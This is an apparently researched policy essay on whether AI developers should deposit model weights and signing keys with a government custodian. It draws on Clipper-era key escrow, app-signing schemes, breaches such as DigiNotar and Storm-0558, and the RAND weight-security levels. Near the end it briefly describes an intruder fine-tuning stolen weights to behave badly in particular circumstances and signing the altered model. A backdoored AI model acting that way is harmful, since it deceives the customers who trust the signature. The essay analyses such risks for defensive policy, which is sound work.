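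People who worry mainly about loss favour many copies. *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies* (2019), a study of digital archives, recommends keeping at least four copies of an encryption key and checking them regularly, because an archive that loses every copy loses everything encrypted with that key. In the table, theft is almost four times as likely with four copies as with one.

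Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, worked out when a second key is worth having. In his model a key is safe if only the owner has it, lost if nobody has it, leaked if both the owner and an attacker have it, and stolen if only the attacker has it. Schneier, in *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, notes that the idea applies well beyond cryptocurrency. Copied weights would usually count as leaked, since the developer still has the original. Eyal compared a single key with two equally reliable keys, either of which is enough, as with two full copies. He found, in effect, that the second key helps only if each key is more likely to be lost than to be leaked or stolen.

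A developer with a model in service almost certainly fails this test because it already keeps copies of the weights. Suppose its yearly chance of losing every copy is 1 in 1,000, and a deposit removes nearly all of that risk. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.01, the same deposit adds 9.5 in 1,000 to the chance of theft. The deposit would be worthwhile only if losing the weights did almost ten times as much harm as a theft. That could change if the developer were about to go bankrupt and shut down its servers. The case for depositing signing keys is weaker still, since the owner can usually replace a lost key.

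### If the assumptions are wrong

The two-custodian formula assumes that theft from the operator and theft from the depositary are independent, but they may not be. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, studied thieves who find one flaw in a widely used product and exploit it against many organisations. If the operator and the depositary run the same software, a thief could use one flaw to steal from both.

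For a single secret, a link between the two thefts makes little difference. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.01, the combined chance of theft is between 5% and 6% however closely the thefts are linked. The link lowers that chance, because a thief who gets into both places still steals only one secret.

A shared flaw matters much more for the five developers. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flaw that lets a thief into all five companies, then the risk of losing every model without the depositary is about 1 in 1,000, not 3 in 10 million. The shared depositary raises that risk to about 1.1 in 100. This elevenfold increase is still serious, but it is far smaller than a 32,000-fold increase.

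Linked failures also weaken the case for a backup. One fire can destroy two copies kept in the same building, so the chance of losing both may be close to 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Eyal's model assumes that failures are independent too, and he leaves linked failures, such as two employees defecting together, to later work.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same after the deposit, but a thief with the resources for only one attempt will choose the easier target. If that is the depositary, the operator faces fewer attacks, and the total risk is lower than the formula gives. But the operator has to open a route for sending terabytes of weights out of its data centre, and a thief might use that route. The operator may also spend more or less on its own security once a deposit is compulsory.

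Counting thefts treats each one as equally harmful, so the count can fall while expected harm rises. In the earlier example of the careless and careful operators, with an agency whose q is 0.02, the careless operator's risk falls from 10% to 5.9% and the careful one's rises from 2% to 3%, so the average number of thefts falls. But if the careful operator's model would do ten times as much harm if stolen, the expected harm rises by about a fifth.

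Harm may not add up evenly across several thefts either. If one stolen model already lets a criminal group do most of what it wants, stealing the other four adds little harm, and the chance of at least one theft matters most. That chance is lower with a shared depositary (23.4%) than with five separate ones (26.4%). But the shared depositary is far worse if the worst outcome is a rival state getting every leading model at once.

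## What happened when governments sought copies of encryption keys?

No law has yet created a depositary for model weights, so nobody can measure how often one would leak. The nearest precedent is the US government's attempt in the 1990s to hold copies of the keys that protect telephone calls and messages. Those were decryption keys, and the scheme the government actually built was voluntary, so the precedent is more useful for judging the dangers of holding copies than the effect of compulsion.

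### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted the conversation. Matt Blaze, who was starting out as a cryptographer in AT&T's research laboratories at the time, describes what followed in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) designed a replacement encryption chip, called Clipper, that let the government decrypt calls. AT&T adopted Clipper and recalled the earlier model, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices.

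The White House announced the programme on 16 April 1993. NIST (1993) described it as voluntary, and the Federal Register (1994) notice of the finished standard confirmed that the public did not have to use the standard. The pressure on manufacturers came from export law, which treated encryption as a munition. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad could expect a licence only if its product included escrow.

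Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* describes the procedure as it stood in 1994. Smid managed the programme at NIST and Denning had reviewed its classified technology for the government, so neither was neutral.

Every chip had its own permanent 80-bit device key. Officers from two escrow agents were present while a workstation in a secure facility generated the key and split it into two components. The workstation split the key using exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the device key is 1011 and the first component is a random string, say 0110, the second component is 1101. Combining the two components the same way gives 1011 again. Either component alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key.

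NIST kept one component of the key and a division of the Treasury kept the other, which guarded against theft. Each agent had four encrypted copies of its component on floppy disks in case any were lost, two at its main site and two at a backup site, in safes that took two people to open.

At the start of a call, the two telephones established a session key for that call only. Each chip then sent a 128-bit access field with three parts: the session key encrypted under the device key (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field.

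An agency with a warrant would intercept the call and pass it through a special computer, which used the family key to open the access field and read the chip's serial number. The agency then sent both escrow agents a certificate that identified the chip and the legal authority for the wiretap, and a government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. Two officers from each escrow agent carried its component of the device key to the agency in tamper-evident packaging. The computer combined the components into the device key, decrypted the session key with it, and then used the session key to decrypt the call.

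The agency had to erase the device key when its authority expired. This rule mattered because the key never changed, so anyone who kept it could decrypt any recorded call that the chip had ever encrypted.

The government planned to use the couriers, one of its better protections, only temporarily. In the final system, the agents would send their components electronically so that police could start decrypting within two hours of a valid request.

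### What Blaze found, and how the scheme ended

In 1994 Blaze discovered a weakness in the checksum, which was meant to stop people from sending a false access field. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could find, by trial and error, a false field that the receiving chip would accept but that was useless to the police. The user could then keep the strong encryption and avoid the escrow.

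Denning and Smid answered that the search took about 42 minutes, far too long for a telephone call, and that later encryption cards for email would pause or lock after too many false fields. The flaw did not expose anyone's key, but it meant the government could build a depositary, accept the risk of theft, and still be unable to read the calls it cared about. A depositary for weights has a similar problem, because a developer could hand over a damaged file or an older model. Running the deposited model would reveal damage, but might not reveal that the model was old.

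The telephones cost more than $1,000 each, and early in 1993 officials planned to buy 9,000 of them. Blaze wrote in a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. NIST did not withdraw its *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until October 2015.

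Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw, because it required special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no cost, and because its growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers. Hardly anyone used the Clipper chips, so thieves had little reason to steal keys from the escrow agents. Clipper's history therefore can't show whether he is right about the database, and it gives no usable estimate of the yearly risk of theft from a depositary.

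### The objections of 1997 and 2015

After Clipper, officials promoted broader schemes under the name "key recovery". *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined what such schemes would have to do to satisfy the police. Most of the same specialists wrote a second analysis, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), when the director of the FBI, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, renewed the demand for access.

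In 1997, the police wanted access to keys within two hours at any time of day, without the owner's knowledge, for live communications as well as stored files. They also wanted every country to adopt the system. Some of the specialists' objections apply to any deposit, while others apply only to one that has to meet these demands.

The broadest objection is that escrow opens a second path to the data, outside the owner's control. This is true of any deposit, and the two-custodian formula quantifies it. Police access makes the second path more dangerous because it only works if kept secret from the owner, who has more reason than anyone else to notice a wrongful release. A depositary could avoid this added danger by telling the owner whenever someone opens the deposit.

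A depositary also gathers many people's secrets in one place, so everyone who relies on it is exposed if its security fails. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues pointed to the recent breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which numerous federal agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on one badly protected institution. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable secrets offline or split them among several holders, but the 2015 paper called both impractical if police need rapid access. The 1997 report was less absolute, accepting that splitting a key can reduce the risk but warning that it at least doubles the agents' costs and leaves a weak point where a machine puts the key back together.

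Insiders are also a danger in any deposit, since an employee may sell a key or give in to blackmail. Forged requests from outsiders are mainly a danger in very large schemes. Abelson and colleagues counted over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone in 1997. For each request, a recovery centre would have to verify who was asking, whether the court order was genuine, and whether it covered the right person and period. With a two-hour deadline, staff might have no time to resolve doubts. A depositary dealing with one agency a few times a year could check a request by telephoning someone it knew there.

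The objection about forward secrecy is narrower. Many communication systems create a new key for each session and destroy it afterwards, so an intruder who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Escrow removes this protection because someone has to keep the means to decrypt old messages. If the police can read the past year's messages, so can a thief who breaks into the escrow system. Stored files lack this protection anyway, because their owners must keep the keys to read them again. Modern communication systems also often use one temporary key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it, so an escrow agent with that key could forge messages as well as read them.

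The complexity of an escrow scheme depends heavily on its scale. In 1997 there were more than 800 encryption products, and the specialists expected a worldwide scheme to involve thousands of escrow agents and hundreds of billions of session keys. In 2015 they warned that hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to build and test the new features. Clipper supported their general point, because outsiders found several flaws in it even though the NSA had designed it. A single depositary that receives files from a few companies would be much simpler, but it would still need new procedures for transferring, storing and deleting them.

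The last objection is cost. The 1997 report roughly estimated it at "potentially many billions of dollars", but noted that nobody had yet produced a workable economic model. Much of the expense would come from paying trusted staff to answer requests around the clock. Only a scheme with urgent deadlines needs this, but guarding valuable secrets for years is expensive in any scheme.

Neither paper measured how often escrow agents lose keys, so both rely on expert judgement about how such systems fail. The specialists objected to turning local key recovery into a secret worldwide service for governments, but they did not object to every spare key. In 1997 they accepted that a business might want to recover the keys to its own stored files, under its own control and with people who knew one another. By 2015, they noted, many corporations were already escrowing the keys to their devices.

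### The case for access, and some narrower proposals

Denning and Smid argued that court-approved wiretaps had been essential in solving serious crimes, including terrorism and organised crime, and that encryption without a way in would make them useless. They relied on the separation of duties to prevent abuse. The escrow officers handled the key components but could not operate the decrypting computer, while the police could operate it but had no components. Nobody saw a key in readable form. Denning and Smid described these safeguards in detail but did not assess how well they would work.

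Early predictions that encryption would harm police work were wrong. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and in the worst case none. According to Blaze, investigators met encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps reported for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures are only partly reassuring, because they leave out locked phones and because police may not bother to apply for a wiretap they expect to be unreadable.

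By 2016 the main complaint was about encrypted phones. The National Academies' *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016) records a workshop at which Richard Littlehale, presenting the law enforcement view, said that police were not asking for perfect access and that even unsophisticated criminals cause a great deal of misery. He also asked why people consider some companies secure even though those companies can read their customers' data, but insist that other products are secure only if the user alone can read the data. Bud Tribble, speaking for Apple, replied that attackers could keep targeting a permanent access mechanism, whereas Apple can fix ordinary flaws as it learns of them.

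The answer to Littlehale's question depends on who already has the key. A company that can already read the data can answer a warrant without making another copy of anything, but a company that can't must create a new way to reach the data if the law requires access. AI developers are like the first kind of company because they always have their own weights.

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist, proposed a narrower form of escrow at the workshop, which would use threshold sharing to divide each key among separate agents. Suppose there are five agents, any three pieces are enough to recover the key, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of having its piece stolen. If the thefts are independent, a thief has about a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of getting three pieces. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, objected that the agents' systems would almost certainly share some software. If a flaw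 in that software had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exposing all five pieces, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the risk from independent thefts.

Lampson also suggested storing the escrowed key on the phone, sealed so that only the agents could open it. A thief would then have to steal the phone and defeat several agents. Kevin Bankston, another participant, pointed out that some governments could seize phones in large numbers. Lampson thought such governments would more likely order manufacturers to provide access. He accepted that his scheme would reduce security somewhat, but considered the extra risk small compared with the weaknesses computers already have.

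The participants disagreed most about whether such a scheme could stay secure in daily use. The internet's naming system keeps its most important signing keys offline and divides control of them among several people, who have to meet in person. That is too expensive for a service in constant use. Blaze guessed that police might need the system every hour or even every 15 minutes. American courts reported 3,554 federal and state wiretaps in 2014, or about one every two and a half hours, and requests to open seized phones would add to that. Brian LaMacchia, a cryptographer at Microsoft, said that high-value secrets are safest offline, but that an access system for the police would probably have to be online. The workshop had no finished design to test, so it could not settle whether Lampson's estimate of the risk was right.

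### Access systems that governments did get

Governments had more success with telephone networks, where laws require carriers to build in a way for police to listen. But Abelson and colleagues report in their 2015 paper that in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the lawful-access interface of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to the calls of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months. The interface gave them the conversations directly, so they did not need to steal a key.

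The same paper reports that the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with American wiretap requirements and found security problems in every one submitted. In 2010 an IBM researcher found that a Cisco design for lawful interception on internet networks was insecure, but several European carriers had already installed insecure versions. Chinese agents also broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the Americans were watching. A register of which models a government is examining, and why, could attract the same interest even if it held no keys.

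These cases concern compelled access, since no carrier had to deposit a key. The closest case in the paper to a theft from a depositary is the 2011 attack on the security company RSA. Thieves took seed keys, the starting values from which its customers' login devices derived other keys. RSA held those values as part of its own business rather than under a legal requirement, but a single break-in weakened the security of many organisations at once.

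Opponents of access selected all these examples and did not count the interception systems that have run for years without a known intrusion. They described the number of exploited systems as "small but troubling". The NSA's tests are better evidence of how common weaknesses are because they include every switch submitted, not just those that were attacked, but they don't measure how often break-ins occur. The Greek case shows that intruders can use a government's access route against the government itself, and that ten months can pass before anyone stops them.

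### What carries over to model weights

The objections about a second path, a concentrated target and dishonest insiders apply fully to weights. Stolen weights would also be easier to exploit than a stolen Clipper device key, because a thief could use them without intercepting anything. The Clipper key would let him listen only to calls he had intercepted from one telephone.

Much of the rest came from the demand for speed. An agency that wants to test a model can usually wait several days for the weights, so it could keep them offline, require two people to open the store, and send them by courier on sealed drives, much as Clipper's agents did with floppy disks. S. 2938 would allow these precautions but not require them. A short statutory deadline for emergency tests could bring back the pressure for a permanent online connection.

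There would also be few depositors. Five companies now submit models to CAISI, so officials could know the responsible staff at each by name. That would make a forged request much harder to pass off as genuine than in a scheme with 17,000 police agencies. But each deposit would be far more valuable than one person's telephone key, and a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal it.

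Testing does not have to be secret from the developer either. The developer can see the request, send staff, keep logs and object if something looks wrong. Police could not give a wiretap suspect any of these protections. Forward secrecy has no direct equivalent for weights, which are a stored file rather than a stream of messages. The nearest comparison is a retired model. If the developer has deleted its copies but the agency has kept one, a thief can still steal the model.

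Testing deposited weights is in one respect more dangerous than key escrow. Most of Clipper's key components would never have left their safes, because police would never have obtained a warrant for most telephones. An agency that takes weights for testing will load every model onto working computers in usable form. Splitting a deposit among several agents protects it between tests but not during them, since the agents have to reassemble the whole model to run it.

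The government can also test a model on the developer's own servers, an alternative that police did not have. A wiretap is useless unless the police can recover what the suspect said, but a tester mostly wants to know how a model responds to the tester's own questions. The developer can provide this access even for tests that need fine-tuning. The government then has to protect its login credentials and the test results, but it holds no second copy of the weights that could be stolen or leaked.

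## Why is a deposited signing key a different danger?

Unlike a copy of a model's weights, a copy of a signing key does harm even if the depositary never leaks it, because a signature no longer shows whether the developer or the depositary made it. Depositing a copy of either one also increases the risk of theft.

### Either holder could have signed

Cryptographers call a signature non-repudiable if the signer cannot credibly deny having made it. A signature has this property only if one party controls the private key. Suppose a developer signs a model, and a customer later finds another signed version that leaks the customer's data. If only the developer ever had the key, either the developer signed the bad version or it let someone else use the key. If an agency also has the key, each can blame the other, and nobody can settle the dispute from the signature because both copies of the key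 produce equally valid signatures.

Each key holder could show a log of what its own equipment signed, but neither has much reason to believe the other's. A dishonest developer could also exploit this doubt by releasing a harmful version and blaming the agency.

How much this matters depends on what the signature is for. A signature on a contract is valuable mainly because it proves who signed. Customers mainly want the signature on a software update to keep malicious code out, and it still does that if both holders of the key are honest and secure. But an investigator who traces a bad update has to search two organisations instead of one.

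A spare copy of a signing key brings little benefit, since the owner can usually replace a lost key. The difficulty is getting everyone else to accept the new public key. Android phones, for example, normally install an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed app. A developer who lost that key traditionally had to publish a new app and ask every user to switch. A spare key is most useful in cases like this, although there are other ways to prepare for a loss.

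### What the federal rules allow

NIST's guideline on key management advises against backing up a private signing key ("No (in general)") because "support for non-repudiation would be in question". The wording is the same in the fifth edition (Barker, 2020) and the draft sixth edition (Barker and Barker, 2025). Both allow the exception mentioned earlier for keys such as a certification authority's, but then "any backed up keys shall be stored under the owner's control". A deposit with an outside agency would not meet that condition. The rule against archiving signing keys, or keeping them after their period of use has ended, has no exceptions.

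In the draft, Barker and Barker advise an owner considering a backup to compare the time needed to recover the old key with the time needed to create a new one and distribute its public half. They say an owner who recovers a key should use it only for the immediate need and then replace it. Alternatively, they suggest that the owner generate a second key pair in advance, distribute its public key, and switch to that pair if the first private key becomes unavailable. This provides most of the benefit of a backup without creating a second copy of any key.

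The same problem arises if a central facility generates and distributes signing keys. In the fifth edition, Elaine Barker warns that such keys give only weak support for non-repudiation, and recommends that users who need it generate their own. A company that generates keys for its staff can still show that a signature came from the company, but not which employee made it. A law that had an agency issue signing keys to AI developers would therefore weaken the developers' signatures, even if the agency promised to delete its copies.

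The US government treats its employees' signing keys and decryption keys in opposite ways. The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the U.S. Federal PKI Common Policy Framework* (2025) sets the rules for certificates that agencies issue to staff, contractors and devices. It requires escrow of the keys that decrypt employees' data, which lets an agency recover files when the employee cannot or will not. But anyone who generates a signing key for an employee must not keep a copy after delivering it, and nobody may archive the key. Employees may not use one key for both signing and encryption, so an agency can escrow the decryption key without being able to sign as the employee.

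The rules on backup depend on how much damage losing the key would do. The Federal PKI Policy Authority forbids backing up an employee's signing key if it is held on hardware such as an identity card, since the agency can issue a new card. A key held in software may be backed up, but the employee must keep control of the copy. A certification authority must back up its own signing key and store a copy at another site, with at least two people needed to access it, because losing the key would affect everyone who relies on the authority. Even so, under the policy, certification authorities' private keys "are never escrowed".

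These rules do not bind AI companies, and the federal policy explicitly excludes code-signing certificates. They are still good evidence of expert opinion, because the government could have escrowed its own employees' signing keys and chose not to.

### Three kinds of compulsion in software signing

To reach customers, software companies must already meet deposit, custody and registration requirements set by private bodies.

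| | Play App Signing | Hardware rule for code signing | Android developer verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2021, for new apps | June 2023 | September 2026, in four countries |
| Who imposes it | Google, on apps in its store | CA/Browser Forum, an industry body | Google, on certified Android phones |
| Who holds the private key | Google, and the developer if it keeps a copy | The developer, or a signing service it hires | The developer, or Google for apps under Play App Signing |
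| What an attacker at the central party could do | Sign altered apps from many developers | Issue false certificates | Alter the register and learn developers' identities |

#### Deposit: Play App Signing

Since August 2021, Google Play has accepted new apps only as "app bundles". The developer uploads the parts of an app, and Google assembles a package for each type of phone. Every package needs a signature, so Google has to hold the app's signing key. The developer signs uploads with a separate upload key, so Google can check that they come from the developer before signing the packages.

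The arrangement solves the problem of lost keys. A developer who loses the upload key can ask Google to accept a new one, and users notice nothing. Google can also move an app to a new signing key, a process it calls a key upgrade. It stores the keys on the same infrastructure as its own keys, with hardware protection that few small developers could match. For a hobbyist who would otherwise keep the key in a file on a laptop, the deposit probably makes theft less likely, provided that Google generates the key and the hobbyist keeps no copy. A developer who keeps a copy, perhaps to sign the same app for another store, has to protect the key in two places.

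Critics objected that Google could alter an app, or a government could order it to, and phones would accept the result as the developer's own work. Google responded with an optional feature called code transparency. The developer lists hashes of the app's compiled code and signs the list with a third key, which Google never receives. Anyone with the developer's public key can then check whether an installed app's code matches the list.

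Code transparency in effect restores the signature that only the developer can make, which the deposit took away. It can reveal an alteration but does not prevent one. Android does not check the feature's list of code files during installation, so an altered app would run normally and the change would go unnoticed until somebody checked. The list also leaves out images, settings and other files that are not code. If Google sent an altered version to a single person, that person would have to run the check to detect it.

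The deposit gives Google less new power than it would give a government agency. Google already writes much of the privileged software on these phones and could interfere with an app in other ways. An agency that received an AI developer's signing key would usually gain a new ability.

#### Custody rule: certified hardware

Since June 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and software makers set rules for certificates, has required companies that sign code to keep the private key in certified hardware. Previously, a company with an ordinary certificate could store the key as a file, which thieves could copy and use to sign malware. The makers of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies.

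The certification authority has to obtain evidence that the key is in suitable hardware, for example by supplying the device or checking a signed statement from the device, but it doesn't receive the private key. A mandate can therefore improve how keys are stored, and a central party can check compliance, without requiring companies to deposit their keys. A company may choose to pay a signing service to hold the key in the service's own hardware.

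The rule makes keys harder to copy but does much less to prevent their misuse. In 2020, Russian intruders inserted malicious code into software from the American company SolarWinds, which then signed and distributed it. Keeping the key in a hardware module would not have prevented this, because a module does not check the software it signs for malicious code. The number of thefts the rule has prevented is hard to judge, because companies that lose a signing key often have little reason to announce it.

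#### Registration: Android developer verification

Google's newest requirement is that developers identify themselves to the company and register their apps, including those distributed outside its store. In *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), Google's director for Android app safety explains that the requirement is meant to stop malicious actors from hiding behind anonymity. Developers do not have to deposit a signing key to comply.

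Verification opened to all developers in March 2026. On 30 September, Google began enforcing it in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from seven stores, including its own and Samsung's. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reported in November that the requirement will apply in every country from January 2027 and extend to every source of apps over several months. The requirement covers certified phones, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, estimates that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, 2026).

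Most developers have little to do, because Google's store registers 99% of apps automatically, according to its *Android developer verification*. Google also told Help Net Security that registered apps account for over 99% of installations. Because that figure counts installations rather than apps, many rarely installed apps could still be unregistered.

The campaign Keep Android Open lists "evidence of the developer's private signing key" among the things developers must upload. Developers can provide such evidence without handing over the key itself. In the fifth edition of the NIST guideline, Elaine Barker describes a common method, called proof of possession, in which the owner signs some information with the private key and the registrar checks the signature with the public key. A register that works this way contains no private keys to steal, but an intruder could still learn who the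 developers are or attach his own public key to someone else's app.

Registration could make developers' keys more attractive to thieves. A criminal who does not want to give Google his name can try to steal a registered developer's key or take over their account, and malware signed with a registered key may then install without a warning. Enforcement began only about two months ago, so it is too early to tell whether such thefts will rise.

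daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google’s Android developer verification plan is an ‘existential’ threat* summarises F-Droid's complaint that Google's plan enforces a single signature for each app. F-Droid builds many apps from their published source code and signs them with its own keys, so its version of an app can have a different signature from the developer's. If the register accepts only the developer's key, F-Droid's version will not install normally. Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores, but F-Droid would still depend on Google's rules and often on each developer's cooperation.

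Other critics object to the fee, the identity checks and Google's control over which apps people can install. A petition against the plan had more than 318,500 signatures when Cybernews published *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans*. The Keep Android Open campaign claims that there is "no opt-out", which is an exaggeration. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without a fee or government identification, and users can install unregistered apps from a computer or through Google's "advanced flow". The advanced flow requires users to change a developer setting, pass checks for signs of coercion and wait 24 hours, according to *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027*. The campaign argues more convincingly that this exception may not last. As Cybernews relays the argument, Google provides the advanced flow through Play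 Services and could remove it without updating the operating system.

These objections are mostly about power and would apply even if Google's register were perfectly secure. A government that registered AI developers' public keys would avoid the danger of deposited signing keys, but it would gain similar power if customers could run only models with a registered signature.

### How central parties have failed

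In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading American officials' email with forged login tokens. A token is a signed statement that a user has logged in. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software made its email service accept the same key for business and government accounts. The intruders reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

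The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the case for the government, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after a replacement caused an outage, and it had no automatic system to do it. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, and the board found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. The case shows that a very large technology company can lose control of a key that protects many organisations and fail to notice. It is not evidence that a depositary is worse than an owner, because the key was Microsoft's own and not a deposit.

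A central party can also do great damage without losing a key. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone then used that certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware modules, but the intruder controlled the systems that sent signing requests to the modules. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and kept it from the public until the end of August. Browser makers then stopped trusting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. DigiNotar vouched for other people's public keys, so a registry of public keys faces the same danger.

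In 2018, Trustico, a British reseller of website certificates, exposed its customers' private keys without any intruder being involved. It had generated many of the keys on its own site and kept copies. When it asked the certification authority DigiCert to revoke a large number of certificates, DigiCert wanted evidence that the keys had been compromised, and Trustico's chief executive emailed it about 23,000 of them. Emailing the keys compromised them, so industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the certificates. The federal rule against keeping a copy after delivery would have prevented the incident.

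In 2011, thieves stole seed keys from RSA. These were shared secrets for logging in, not signing keys, but like a signing key, they could let whoever had them pass as someone else. The defence company Lockheed Martin detected an attack a couple of months later, and RSA confirmed that the attackers had used information from the theft. RSA then offered to replace customers' login devices, which meant sending out hardware on a very large scale.

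No law required these secrets to be given to the central party, and people remember the cases because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often custodians fail. Microsoft could at least stop accepting the stolen key, and DigiCert could revoke the 23,000 certificates, but replacing a key did not undo harm already done, such as intruders reading officials' email.

### Keys that sign photographs, chip firmware and models

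A content provenance record is signed information about how someone made or edited a picture, video or other file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators can attach these records. If an agency held a copy of a news organisation's signing key, it could sign a false photograph in that organisation's name. Even if it never did, anyone who disliked a genuine photograph could suggest that the agency had faked it. This doubt removes much of the record's value, because its only purpose is to establish where a file came from.

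In 2025, a user showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it had not genuinely taken. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation can also cast doubt on honest photographers' earlier pictures. Barker and Barker advise that after a key is compromised, somebody must assess whether to accept signatures made before the revocation date. An independent timestamp can show that a signature existed before the compromise. After a theft from a depositary, however, the date the compromise began may be unknown.

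Replacing a key is hardest for firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. A chip often contains a public key, or its hash, that nobody can change after manufacture, and it runs only firmware with a matching signature. In 2023, criminals published firmware keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, and for some machines the manufacturer could not replace the public key built into the hardware. The same would apply to an AI chip unless its designers had included spare keys or another way to revoke the old one.

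These keys are more valuable when they sign firmware for AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. If firmware carried out the check, someone with the manufacturer's signing key could install a version that gave a false location. A government might want a copy of the key so it could always update the chips, but a thief who stole that copy could defeat the controls the government wanted to enforce.

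For one family of signature methods, a second copy of the key is dangerous even if nobody steals it. Stateful hash-based signatures, which the NSA recommends for firmware because they should resist quantum computers, use a large set of one-time keys. The signer must keep count of the keys it has used, because signing two different messages with the same one-time key can let an attacker forge a signature on a third. If a manufacturer and a depositary each had a copy and signed without coordinating their counts, they could use the same one-time key for different messages. Barker and Barker call for additional protection of backups for this reason.

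Developers can sign model files in much the same way as software. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool it developed with companies including Google and Nvidia. The tool calculates a hash of every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A user who checks the signature can detect any change to the weights after signing. The signature does not stop anyone from copying the weights or show that the model was safe when the developer signed it.

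The tool can work without a long-lived private key. With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, signs the model with a newly generated key and then discards the key. A public log records the event, so others can still check the signature years later. Because no key is kept, a law requiring developers to deposit their signing keys would make no sense for this system, or would push developers back to permanent keys that thieves can steal. Sigstore does concentrate trust in the login provider and the authority that issues the certificates, which could fail as DigiNotar did. Developers who watch the public log have a chance to notice a false certificate in their name.

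Signing keys can also protect the weights. In the Weight Custody Manifest, the voluntary scheme described earlier, the developer signs the conditions for releasing a model's decryption key. Someone with a copy of the signing key could sign looser conditions and perhaps obtain the decryption key for their own machine. Depositing the signing key could therefore endanger the weights.

The risk is greater still if one depositary holds both the weights and the key that signs them. An intruder could copy the weights, fine-tune them to behave badly in particular circumstances and sign the altered model as the developer's own. Customers who checked the signature would find nothing wrong. An agency that needs the weights for testing does not need the signing key, since it can verify the developer's signature with the public key.

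## Would a central custodian protect weights better than the developer?

How much escrow adds to the risk of theft depends on how well the custodian guards its copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the usual standard for judging this. It sets out what an AI developer needs to stop different kinds of thieves, and it also applies to a custodian because a custodian would face the same thieves.

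### Five levels of security

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Most of these methods have worked in real attacks on other targets. They range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. The experts judged that eight of the 38 methods were probably too difficult for criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states.

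A defence against one method of theft does little against another. A developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a spare copy that nobody monitors. RAND therefore grouped the defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which adds measures to the level below and should stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
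|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; checks for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central storage sites; at most 20 people able to make copies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; no access for third parties |
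| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or tamper-proof devices; armed guards; no way to recover a lost key |

There is a wide gap between SL4 and SL5, the top two security levels. The leading states can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they give top priority to only a handful, which are the ones SL5 is meant to stop. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

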